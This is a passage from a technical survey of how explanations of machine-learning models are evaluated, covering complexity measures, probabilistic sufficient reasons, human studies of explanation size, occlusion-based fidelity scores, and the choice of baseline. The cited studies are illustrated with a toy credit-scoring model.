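where z keeps the k highest-ranked features of the input x and takes random values for the rest, ℓ is a measure of error and ε is a tolerance. In the credit model, let ℓ be the absolute difference between the scores, and let each free feature be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The Shapley ranking puts "no arrears" first, followed by income and employment in a tie. Fixing "no arrears" and income leaves an average error of 0.05, all of it from home ownership. The ranking from one-at-a-time removal starts with "no arrears" and home ownership, and fixing those leaves an error of 0.10, because a quarter of the random variants lack both income and employment.

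At a tolerance of 0.08, the Shapley values have an effective complexity of two and one-at-a-time removal needs at least three features, which reverses their order by entropy. At a tolerance of 0.03, the Shapley ranking needs four features, while removal needs only three if the tie among its zeros is broken so that income or employment comes next. Effective complexity also requires access to the model, and it partly measures fidelity because it depends on whether the explanation ranks the right features first.

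### Rules, trees, counterfactuals and prototypes

Testers measure the complexity of a set of rules by counting the rules, the conditions in each rule and the overlap between rules. Overlap can mean the inputs that satisfy two rules or the conditions that appear in several rules. In the credit model, the two approval rules, high income and long employment, have one condition each. They share no conditions, but eight of the 32 possible inputs satisfy both.

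For a tree, a tester can count the depth (the length of the longest path from top to bottom), the number of leaves (where the paths end), or the length of the path that a particular input follows. A tree of depth ten can have 1,024 leaves, but following one prediction requires checking at most ten conditions. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, remark that everyone would prefer a tree with five nodes to one with 5,000, but that it is unclear whether designers should first reduce the number of nodes or shorten the paths. Path length seems more relevant for explaining a single prediction.

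For a counterfactual, many testers report both the number of changed features and the distance from the original input x, for example Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / sᵢ, where x′ is the counterfactual and sᵢ is the typical spread of feature i. A counterfactual with few changes can still be far from the input. LEAF's counterfactual for the heart patient made three changes, one of which was a very large drop in blood pressure. Distance reflects how hard the change would be to make more than how hard the explanation is to read.

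Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez measure the complexity of a prototype explanation by counting its examples. They compared three methods that each chose six pictures for every class of handwritten digit, so all three had the same complexity. The methods' scores for how badly the chosen pictures represented the model's classes ranged from 0.04 to 0.70.

| Explanation | Units of complexity | Example from the credit model |
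|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Features above a threshold; entropy; Gini index (higher is simpler); effective complexity | Shapley values: four non-zero features, 1.34 nats, Gini 0.32 |
| Rule set | Rules; conditions per rule; overlap | Two rules for approval, one condition each, overlapping on 8 of 32 inputs |
| Tree | Depth; leaves; length of the path used | Ask about income, then employment: depth 2, three leaves, a path of 1 for anyone with a high income |
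| Counterfactual | Features changed; distance | For the applicant with all five features, refusal requires two changes: no high income and no long employment |
| Prototypes | Number of examples | One typical approved applicant: size 1 |

### Problems with comparing sizes

These units cannot be converted into each other. A rule with four conditions and an attribution over four features both have size four, but a reader only has to check whether each condition of the rule holds, whereas they have to weigh the attribution's four numbers against one another. Sizes can also be hard to compare within a single type of explanation. LIME explains a photograph by scoring patches, while other methods score individual pixels, so the same marked bird might count as three features or several thousand. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez conclude that no single set of metrics can cover all explanation methods.

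The type of unit an explanation uses can matter more than the number of units. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measured how much explanations improved predictions of a question-answering model's behaviour. Whole sentences helped more than isolated words or word fragments, and in one format, naming three features helped no more than naming one. Format may matter less for users' effort. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 participants reported much the same task load with each of three formats, which included rules and a visual display. The study did not compare short explanations with long ones.

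The size of an explanation is often just a setting. In LEAF, Amparore and colleagues define conciseness as the maximum number K of non-zero weights that the user sees. In LIME, the user picks K in advance and gets exactly K features, whether or not K is a sensible number for that prediction. SHAP gives every feature a value, and the user keeps the K largest. A report that LIME's explanations have five features and SHAP's have thirty therefore does not show which method is simpler. The choice of K also affects how stable the list of top features appears.

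A better use of K is to report the local concordance, or agreement with the model at a given input, for each value of K. For the credit applicant, keeping only the top three Shapley values lowers it to 0.90, keeping two lowers it to 0.70, and keeping one lowers it to 0.50. A reader can then decide whether each extra feature justifies a longer explanation.

The most basic weakness is that an empty explanation gets the best possible score for size. Entropy excludes this case only because its formula would divide by zero. An attribution that gave all the importance to city living would still get a perfect entropy of 0, even though the model never uses city living. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of an explanation that names the same single concept for every input, which would be as parsimonious as possible and almost certainly wrong. They recommend considering parsimony only after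 fidelity and the various forms of stability. This seems right, because complexity can help choose between two accurate explanations but is not evidence of accuracy.

### How much certainty a short explanation gives up

One way to rule out empty explanations is to look for the smallest explanation that guarantees the prediction. A sufficient reason is a set of the input's features that guarantees the model's decision whatever values the other features take. In the credit model, high income alone is a sufficient reason for approval, so the minimum size is one feature.

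Strict guarantees can require long explanations, so researchers also study δ-sufficient reasons, which only have to make the decision probable:

Pr[ M(z) = M(x) ] ≥ δ

M is the model's decision, and z keeps the chosen features of x while every other feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A δ of 1 gives the strict version, but lowering δ soon allows the empty explanation to qualify again. The lender approves 24 of the 32 possible inputs, so the empty set is a 0.75-sufficient reason for any approved applicant.

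Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, show how sensitive the minimum size is to δ. Their example is a linear model with 1,000 yes/no features. The first feature is worth 1,000 points, each of the others is worth one, and the output is yes if the total is at least 1,250. For an input with every feature present, guaranteeing a yes requires the first feature and any 250 others, 251 in total. If only the first feature is fixed, a random input will have about half of the other 999, and the chance that it has fewer than 250 is tiny. The first feature alone is therefore a 0.999999-sufficient reason, so lowering δ from 1 to 0.999999 shrinks the smallest explanation from 251 features to one.

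Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for any δ below 1, not just values near 1, any increase in δ, however small, multiplies the minimum size by nearly the square root of the number of features for some linear models. The ratio can therefore be arbitrarily large, because the number of features has no limit. Calling an explanation "the shortest possible" is thus close to meaningless without the value of δ.

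Finding the shortest explanation is also hard. Even for decision trees, no fast algorithm can do it for every δ unless P = NP. For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid the difficulty by letting δ vary slightly. They reason that a refused loan applicant would hardly care whether an explanation holds for 95% or 94.9997% of similar applicants, but would care about its length. Their algorithm picks a random δ close to the requested one and ranks the features by how strongly they support the decision. It then searches for the fewest top-ranked features that reach that δ, estimating the probabilities from random inputs.

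The probabilities assume that the unnamed features are independent and that each is equally likely to take either of its two values, which is seldom true of real features. If high income and long employment always occur together in the lender's records, half of the combinations in the calculation never appear there, and the true certainty of a short explanation could be higher or lower than the stated one.

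### Whether people do better with smaller explanations

All these measures rest on the assumption that people understand smaller explanations better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices in New York with help from a linear model. Participants saw a model that used either two or eight features, with or without its coefficients. The two models made the same rounded predictions on almost all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

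In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed best, while those who saw all eight coefficients guessed worst, even worse than people who saw none. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same results. This is good evidence that a model's size affects how well people can predict its output, although the formula was the model itself and not a post-hoc explanation of a more complicated one.

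Better prediction did not lead to better decisions. People with the small visible model followed its advice no more closely than people with the large hidden one, even though following it would have improved their estimates. Visible coefficients also made it harder to notice a mistake by the model. It added $350,000 per bathroom, so it overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this less than those who could not. In the last experiment, a note pointing out the odd layout nearly eliminated the difference, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment.

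Lage and colleagues varied the size of rule sets in more detail. Their participants used rules to work out which meals or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, a subject nobody knows beforehand. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not pause too long. The rule sets had two, five or ten lines, and two or five terms in each outcome. Other versions varied the number of newly defined concepts or how often a condition recurred.

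| Addition to the rule set | Extra time per correct answer, meals | Extra time per correct answer, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each outcome | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 seconds (not significant) | 1.9 seconds (not significant) |

A new concept cost as much time as five or six extra lines. Giving the concept a name and a line of its own, which ought to make the rules tidier, slowed people down by a further 8 to 13 seconds compared with leaving its conditions in place. The effects of lines and terms were also less certain than those of concepts. After correction for the number of tests, they were significant in only one of the two settings. (The text of the paper says the meals, but its p-values point to the medicines.)

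No kind of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues suggest this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty appeared as extra time. Excluding more than half the recruits may also have contributed, since those who remained had already shown they could do the task. Still, the results are evidence against any score that adds up lines, concepts and repetitions with equal weight, and they give little support for penalising repeated conditions at all.

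More recent work deals with size less directly. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) varied what users of a breast cancer system saw, from no explanation to increasingly detailed ones, and argues that too much detail can increase mental effort. But adding detail changes an explanation's content as well as its length, so the study does not isolate the effect of size. *CoAX* (2026) replaced people with a cognitive model that imitates how they reason from attributions. The model's success at predicting labels showed no consistent trend with the number of features it attended to, but this result still needs to be tested on real participants.

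The most specific advice on length concerns explanations made of concepts, such as recognisable parts of a picture. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a human study by Ramaswamy and colleagues that set an upper limit of 32 concepts. The largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16, and accuracy was highest with at most eight. The paper uses eight as a benchmark, and most of its own explanations are within it. A limit based on a human study is closer to what Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for than an arbitrary cut-off, but a limit of eight visual concepts can't be applied to eight coefficients, which were already too many for the apartment buyers.

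## Fidelity by occlusion on a single input

A short explanation whose surrogate copies the model well can still name features that the model never uses. Occlusion tests check for this error directly. If the named features drive the output, removing them should change it a lot, and keeping only them should leave it roughly unchanged. Researchers have developed many scores from this idea, which differ in how many features they remove, in what order, and in which part of the explanation they use. These details can change which explanation scores best.

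Take the credit model as an example, where removing a feature again means setting it to 0. For the applicant who scores 0.85, the two explanations to compare are the Shapley values (0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.10, 0) and one-at-a-time removal (0, 0, 0.25, 0.10, 0). Both list the features in the order high income (A), long employment (B), no arrears (C), home ownership (D) and city living (E). If alphabetical order breaks ties, the Shapley values rank the features C, A, B, D, E, and one-at-a-time removal ranks them C, D, A, B, E.

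### Removing features in order of rank

In pixel flipping, a tester replaces the pixel that an explanation ranks highest, queries the model, replaces the next pixel as well, and carries on down the ranking. The better the ranking, the sooner the output should fall. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, credit the test to Bach and colleagues (2015). Samek and colleagues extended it to squares of 9 by 9 pixels, which they filled with random values, and summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). In a form now common for text, AOPC is the average fall in the output:

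AOPC = (1/n) Σₖ [ f(x) − f(x without its top k features) ]

Here n is the number of features and k runs from 1 to n. Higher is better.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used two related scores to evaluate RISE, a method that explains an image classifier by covering random parts of the picture. Deletion is the same procedure as pixel flipping, scored by the area under the curve, so lower is better. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. A larger area is better here because it means the classifier's score recovers quickly.

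| Features removed | Model's score, Shapley order | Model's score, one-at-a-time order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When straight lines join the points, the mean area under the deletion curve is 0.395 for the Shapley values and 0.435 for one-at-a-time removal. The AOPC is 0.53 and 0.49, respectively. For insertion, which starts from an applicant with no features, the areas are 0.635 and 0.595. All three scores favour the Shapley values, but the deletion curves cross. The one-at-a-time order is ahead after two removals and far behind after three.

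Samek and colleagues also include the starting point, before anything has changed, in their average. Their formula gives 0.44 and 0.41 for the same two rankings, so readers need to check which formula each paper used before comparing AOPC values.

Breaking ties alphabetically also makes one-at-a-time removal look better than it should. Its explanation gives income, employment and city living the same value, zero, so placing city living last is arbitrary. In four of the six possible orders of those three features, city living is not last, and the area rises from 0.435 to 0.515. An average over all six orders, about 0.49, would be fairer.

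### Removing or keeping a fixed number of features

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced the two scores that researchers now use most often for text. ERASER is a benchmark of seven collections of language tasks, such as judging film reviews or checking claims against a source, in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. An explanation is a set of words R, and the scores are

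comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

where f is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model ought to lose confidence without the words it relied on. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because those words alone ought to support nearly the same prediction. It can even be negative. On reports of medical trials, one model was on average more confident when it saw only the words that its gradients ranked highest than when it saw the whole article.

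An attribution gives every word a number, so a tester must first choose how many of the top-scoring words to keep. DeYoung and colleagues keep as many as people marked on average for that task. They also report the average result over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and call this AOPC too.

In the credit model, the place of the cut decides the result.

| Features named | Comprehensiveness: Shapley | Comprehensiveness: one-at-a-time | Sufficiency: Shapley | Sufficiency: one-at-a-time |
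|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Top 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Top 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

With two features, one-at-a-time removal wins on comprehensiveness and the Shapley values win on sufficiency. With three features, both results reverse.

These results arise because income and employment can replace each other. The Shapley values rank income second. Removing it does not lower the score while employment remains, so comprehensiveness stays at 0.25. Keeping it adds 0.40 to the score, so sufficiency is excellent. Employment ranks third. Removing it along with income makes the score collapse, which improves comprehensiveness, but keeping it adds nothing when income is already kept. One-at-a-time removal ranks home ownership second, because removing it always lowers the score, though only by 0.10, and ranks income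 third.

A tester who reports only one of the two scores, at a single cut, can therefore choose which explanation wins. Reporting both scores at several cuts takes little extra work and would show that the ranking depends on these choices.

### Testing the numbers as well as the order

Deletion, insertion and AOPC use only the order of the features, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the list of feature names. If an attribution exaggerated the importance of home ownership to a thousand times that of city living, the exaggeration would not affect any of these scores. Two other scores do use the attribution values.

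Bhatt and colleagues, who also proposed the entropy measure of complexity, defined faithfulness correlation. A tester draws many random sets S of a fixed size, removes each one, and calculates the correlation between two quantities:

f(x) − f(x without S)  and  Σ φᵢ over the features i in S

A correlation of 1 means that sets with larger total attributions always cause proportionally larger falls. The score doesn't change if all the attributions are multiplied by a positive constant or, since every set has the same size, if a constant is added to all of them.

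Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues (2019), is stricter. As Shanklin and colleagues write it,

infidelity = E[ ( φ·I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ]

where I is a random change to the input and φ·I is the fall in output that the attribution predicts for it. For the applicant, I has a 1 for each removed feature and a 0 for the rest. The score is the average squared error of the prediction, so 0 is perfect. Yeh and colleagues leave the distribution of I to the tester.

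| Score | Features removed | Better | Shapley | One-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | one | higher | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness correlation | two | higher | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Faithfulness correlation | three | higher | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Infidelity | one | lower | 0.016 | 0 |
| Infidelity | any subset, all equally likely | lower | 0.02 | 0.04 |

One-at-a-time removal scores perfectly when the test also removes one feature at a time. This is very weak evidence for the method, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the explanation. Critics of occlusion scores have raised the same worry more generally. They argue that such a score is close to being an attribution method itself, so methods that resemble it may score higher.

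When the test removes larger sets, the Shapley values do better. Their prediction is wrong by 0.20 whenever a set contains just one of income and employment, and right otherwise. The prediction from one-at-a-time removal is wrong by 0.40 whenever a set contains both. Because the errors are squared, the single large one counts for more than the two small ones combined.

An attribution that gave 0.13 each to income and employment, and left the other values unchanged, would be better than either explanation, with an infidelity of about 0.013 over all subsets. No attribution can reach zero, because matching the effect of removing income or employment alone requires both values to be 0, while matching the effect of removing both requires them to sum to 0.40. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, point out the same impossibility for a related test, sensitivity-n. Some of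 an explanation's infidelity therefore arises because one number per feature cannot describe an interaction.

### Features that matter only together

Income and employment are substitutes, but Shanklin and colleagues give an invented credit file with the opposite interaction. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default (a rescaled probability) by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

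The Shapley values split the joint effect of 4 equally between history and credit use, so delinquency and inquiries rank first. One-at-a-time removal assigns the full 4 to each of history and credit use, because correcting either one removes the whole effect, so those two rank first instead.

When only the top feature is removed, the one-at-a-time ranking has higher comprehensiveness than the other ranking, 4 against 3. When the top two are removed, it scores lower, 4 against 5.5, because removing the second half of the pair doesn't reduce the log-odds any further. The best two features to remove are one half of the pair and delinquency, which together lower the log-odds by 7, but neither ranking puts those two first. A ranking by individual importance need not put the most important set of a given size first, but comprehensiveness gives it a lower score when it doesn't.

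Shanklin and colleagues are interested in what the applicant learns. If the lender's record of credit use contained a mistake, a notice based on the top two Shapley values would give the applicant no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either factor the notice lists.

### Why scores from different models are not comparable

Besides comparing explanations of a single model, many researchers use these scores to argue that one model is easier to explain faithfully than another, for example because of its training. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared AOPC scores across models, and argue that such comparisons are unsound.

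Two of their toy models are linear and take four yes/no features. The feature weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both models output 1.0 when all the features are present. The weights are the correct attribution in a linear model of this kind, so a tester can score two perfect explanations. Averaged over removing the top one, two, three and four features, comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second scores higher only because it relies on fewer features, which is a property of the model and belongs under complexity.

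Interactions can do worse than that. Another pair of models is

0.7·(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3·(x₃ or x₄)

0.7·(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3·(x₃ and x₄)

For an input with all four features, AOPC scores across all feature orderings range from 0.325 to 0.60 for the "or" model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the "and" model. The worst explanation of the "and" model therefore scores higher than the best explanation of the "or" model.

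The remedy is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and that input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

In the credit model, the lowest possible AOPC is 0.24, from the order E, A, D, C, B, and the highest is 0.53. The Shapley order reaches this maximum, so its normalised score is 1. The order from one-at-a-time removal has a normalised score of 0.86.

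Edin and colleagues tested the idea on twelve publicly available language models trained to classify text, using eight attribution methods. On very short Yelp reviews, where they could try every ordering, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and around 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

For longer texts, they estimated the limits with a beam search, which builds orderings one word at a time and keeps only the few most promising at each step. They then compared the rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

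| Texts | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness | Ranking of models: sufficiency | Ranking of methods: comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News articles | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

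Normalisation usually changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of attribution methods, most of all for comprehensiveness on news articles. Sufficiency on SNLI was an exception, where the ranking of models did not change.

For a single input and a single model, normalisation cannot change which explanation scores best, because it subtracts the same number from every score and then divides every result by a second number. It can still change how methods rank on average over many inputs, because it gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising except when a tester only wants to rank methods on one model. That seems reasonable, though the 0.81 for SNLI may be a reason to check even then.

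A plain AOPC score needs one query per word, while the beam search needs roughly the square of the number of words, multiplied by the number of orderings it keeps. With five orderings, the search took about a minute on a data-centre chip for a text of a hundred words, and about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. The news articles needed a thousand orderings before the limits settled, possibly because words there act in combination. If the search stops too early, it misses the true limits and the normalised scores are wrong.

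Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On Yelp reviews, the best attribution method, DecompX, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, although both were trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa violates assumptions the methods share, such as that features are independent, but they did not test this.

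It is also hard to say how bad 0.44 is. Zero on this scale is the worst possible ordering, which is unlikely to arise by chance. In the credit model, a random ranking has an average normalised score of 0.45.

### The random ranking as a control

A random ranking contains no information about the model, so its score is a baseline for judging explanations. In the credit model, random orders have an average deletion area of 0.555, and both explanations do much better. One-at-a-time removal does less well at the fixed cuts. Its comprehensiveness of 0.35 is barely better than the average of 0.33 for three features chosen at random, and its sufficiency of 0.40 is worse than the average of 0.33 for two features chosen at random.

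In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues compared random rankings, averaged over ten runs, with three explanation methods: attention (the weights the network places on words), gradients (how steeply the output responds to each word) and LIME. The table gives averages over the five percentage cuts for two of the tasks.

| Ranking | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Claim checking: comprehensiveness | Claim checking: sufficiency |
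|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

All three methods clearly beat the random ranking on film reviews, but only LIME does on claim checking. There, attention ties with the random ranking on sufficiency, and gradients do slightly worse. Without the last row, 0.122 on claim checking would look about as good as the 0.112 that gradients get on film reviews, where a random ranking gets 0.330.

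A study of security software shows how badly a score can mislead without this control. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, examined neural networks that detect vulnerable code. Four of the networks represent a piece of code as a graph, and an explanation of their output is a short list of important nodes. The study used two scores:

fidelity+ = average of [ f(graph) − f(graph without the nodes) ]

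fidelity− = average of 1 − [ f(graph) − f(the nodes alone) ]

Fidelity+ is comprehensiveness and fidelity− is one minus sufficiency, and higher is better for both. On code from real open-source projects, all five explanation methods did well on fidelity−, but so did randomly chosen nodes, which did badly on fidelity+.

The likely reason is that the detectors' output barely changed even when the test masked most of the graph. If a detector still reports a vulnerability with almost all of the graph masked, any handful of remaining nodes will seem sufficient. Cheng and colleagues concluded that fidelity− may not be an adequate measure and focused on fidelity+ from then on.

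LIME beat the same control on one of the other detectors in the study, which read code as a sequence of tokens. On artificial test programs, altering the seven tokens that LIME ranked highest lowered the detector's output by 0.65, compared with 0.10 for seven random tokens. On real code the drops were much smaller, 0.16 and 0.01, but LIME still did far better than chance.

Explanations with high fidelity could still miss many of the lines that trigger a vulnerability. For one detector and explanation method, fidelity was 74% to 92%, but the explanations covered only 7% to 64% of these lines. Cheng and colleagues blame both the explanation methods and the detectors, which they found had learned irrelevant patterns in the text.

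For images, Stassin and colleagues used three dummy explanations that don't depend on the model: a random map, a filter that marks edges, and a blob in the middle of the picture. The random map still ranked well on pixel flipping for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and no fidelity score put all three dummies near the bottom for every model and data set. A high rank for the blob is perhaps understandable, since photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. That doesn't explain the random map's rank, but scattering black pixels over a photograph may confuse a classifier wherever they fall, because the result looks unlike anything in its training data.

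The colour of the replacement pixels also mattered. Stassin and colleagues repeated the tests with black, white and two kinds of random value. For pixel flipping, Kendall's correlation between the resulting rankings of explanation methods was sometimes below 0.2. For a variant that removes whole patches, it was always above 0.85. They recommend testing with several replacement values, and the random map should be tested with each of them too.

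### An application to bank risk reports

These tests need only a model that returns a number, so they also work on large language models. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, gave ChatGPT-5.2 the risk sections of annual reports and asked for a risk score from 0 to 10. They treated each risk heading, with all the text under it, as one feature. Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report, the last before its collapse, scored 10.0, as did Wells Fargo's 2024 report. In Silicon Valley Bank's score, credit risks had Shapley values totaling 4.04, market and liquidity risks 2.75, and general risk factors only 0.22. For the shoe company Crocs, the model scored the change in risk between two years, with the previous year's text as the baseline.

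Chen and Guo checked these attributions by measuring the average change in the model's output after removing the k most important headings and after removing the k least important. The second score, which they call Fi₋, should be small. Cheng and colleagues' similarly named fidelity− is computed by keeping the most important features and should be large. Removing important headings changed the output substantially more than removing unimportant ones, which Chen and Guo take as validation of the attributions.

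Reporting the two ends of the ranking separately is good practice, because a method can find the important features and still misplace the irrelevant ones. But a favourable result was likely from the start. Six headings have only 64 combinations, and the Shapley values are averages over the model's outputs on all of them, including the ones in the test. Chen and Guo report no random ranking for comparison, although six headings have only 20 possible sets of three, and testing all of them would have taken almost no computation.

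Both banks also scored the maximum of 10. If several headings were each alarming enough to produce that score, removing one would change little, as with income and employment.

A tester can compare a risk score before and after removing part of the input, but for generated text the tester first has to choose a number to compare, such as the probability that the model assigns to its original wording.

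## Accuracy loss after removal, and the problem of unrealistic inputs

To judge an explanation method as a whole, a tester can run it on every input in a data set, remove each input's top-ranked features and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. *Learn to Rank* (2026) does this with photographs, removing the highest-ranked regions a little at a time and recording how often the model's first answer is still right. The accuracy reduction is

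(1/N) Σ [ 1(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) − 1(f(xᵢ without its top k features) = yᵢ) ]

where N is the number of inputs, yᵢ is the right answer for input xᵢ, and 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

In the credit model, a cut-off of 0.48 approves everyone who has high income, long employment or both. Suppose the data set contains each of the 32 possible applicants once and all the model's decisions on them are correct. Removing a feature again means setting it to 0, and alphabetical order breaks ties.

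| Features removed per applicant | Accuracy, Shapley order | Accuracy, one-at-a-time order | Accuracy, random order (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 43.8% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 31.3% | 62.5% |

Both explanation methods do far better than random removal. Accuracy also shows whether the named features decide outcomes, which a change in a single output does not. Removing "no arrears" lowers an applicant's score by 0.25 but never turns an approval into a refusal, so it has no effect on accuracy. But accuracy does not reflect score changes that don't cross the cut-off, and an average over many applicants cannot show whether any one applicant's explanation is right.

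Lost information cannot explain an accuracy as low as the 25% in the table, because a lender who knew nothing about the applicants could approve them all and be right 75% of the time. The model does worse because it treats a 0 as "no" rather than "unknown".

### Lost information or a strange input

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect can be on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A ResNet-50 classifier was right 76.68% of the time on the original pictures. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the useful information, but the original network could not use it because the altered pictures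 were out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike anything in its training data.

A bad explanation can therefore look good. Hooker and colleagues also built a data set with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Removing those features from the inputs of an already trained linear model still lowered its accuracy fairly quickly. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

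Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a better argument. They point out that when a single trained model's output changes after features are replaced, the replacement is clearly the cause. They worry instead about what determines the model's response to it. If a network has learned to classify single words as positive or negative, and a tester replaces the word with a mask symbol that never appeared in training, the network's answer depends largely on its random starting weights and its training settings. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but this score partly reflects those weights and settings. This argument is stronger than the one about accuracy because it also applies to a test on a single input.

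### Choosing the baseline value

If the tester removes both income and employment from the applicant who scores 0.85, the result depends on the baseline values that replace them.

| Baseline values for income and employment | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 0.45 | Refused |
| The mean, 0.5, for both | 0.65 | Approved |
| Each sampled separately from the 32 profiles | 0.85 or 0.45 | Approved three times in four |

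None of these replacements is obviously right. A 0 means the applicant does not have a high income, a value of 0.5 matches no applicant, and sampling gives different answers on different draws. If income and employment always go together in the records, setting only income to 0 also produces a combination that never occurs in them. Sampling income from applicants with the same employment status avoids this, but it always returns the original value, so the tester has removed nothing.

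For photographs, the baseline that replaces removed pixels is commonly black, the mean colour, random noise or a blurred copy. Blur looks more natural than a black patch but keeps broad shapes and colours, which may be enough for the model to recognise the object. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures by deletion, the test that removes the most important pixels first. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline.

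They also proved that the problem exists even for linear models. With a baseline of zero, the best deletion scores go to methods such as occlusion and integrated gradients (which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one). If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the best scores go to the plain gradient and to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. This happens because setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, while adding noise changes it by half the weight on average. For example, under the zero baseline, a feature with weight 2 and value 1 changes the output by 2, and one with weight 1 and value 5 changes it by 5. Under noise, the average changes are 1 and 0.5, so the ranking of the two features reverses.

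Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove information while keeping the picture similar to known examples. They measured information by the strength of the model's outputs, and similarity by the distance to the nearest known example in the model's internal representation. None of the baselines they tested did well on both. Using another model to fill the gaps with plausible content did not solve the problem either. For most baselines, the classifier made a confident prediction even when the baseline filled the whole picture.

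Insertion, which starts from a picture made of baseline values and restores the most important pixels first, ranked the methods more consistently across 11 baselines. This consistency offers limited reassurance, because 80% of the score accumulated while the pictures were still far from anything familiar. Methods may therefore score well for making the picture recognisable quickly. Picard and colleagues propose a baseline image designed to activate the network's last hidden layer as little as possible. This baseline improves the trade-off, but a tester has to make a new one for every model.

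With text, a tester can delete words or replace them. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing the same random words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, so any difference in accuracy came from the removal method. Using a mask symbol and making the network ignore the removed positions reduced accuracy the least. Averaging over plausible replacement words, sampled from a language model, regularly gave accuracy more than ten percentage points below the best method. This is surprising because sampled words should look the most natural, but they may also introduce false evidence.

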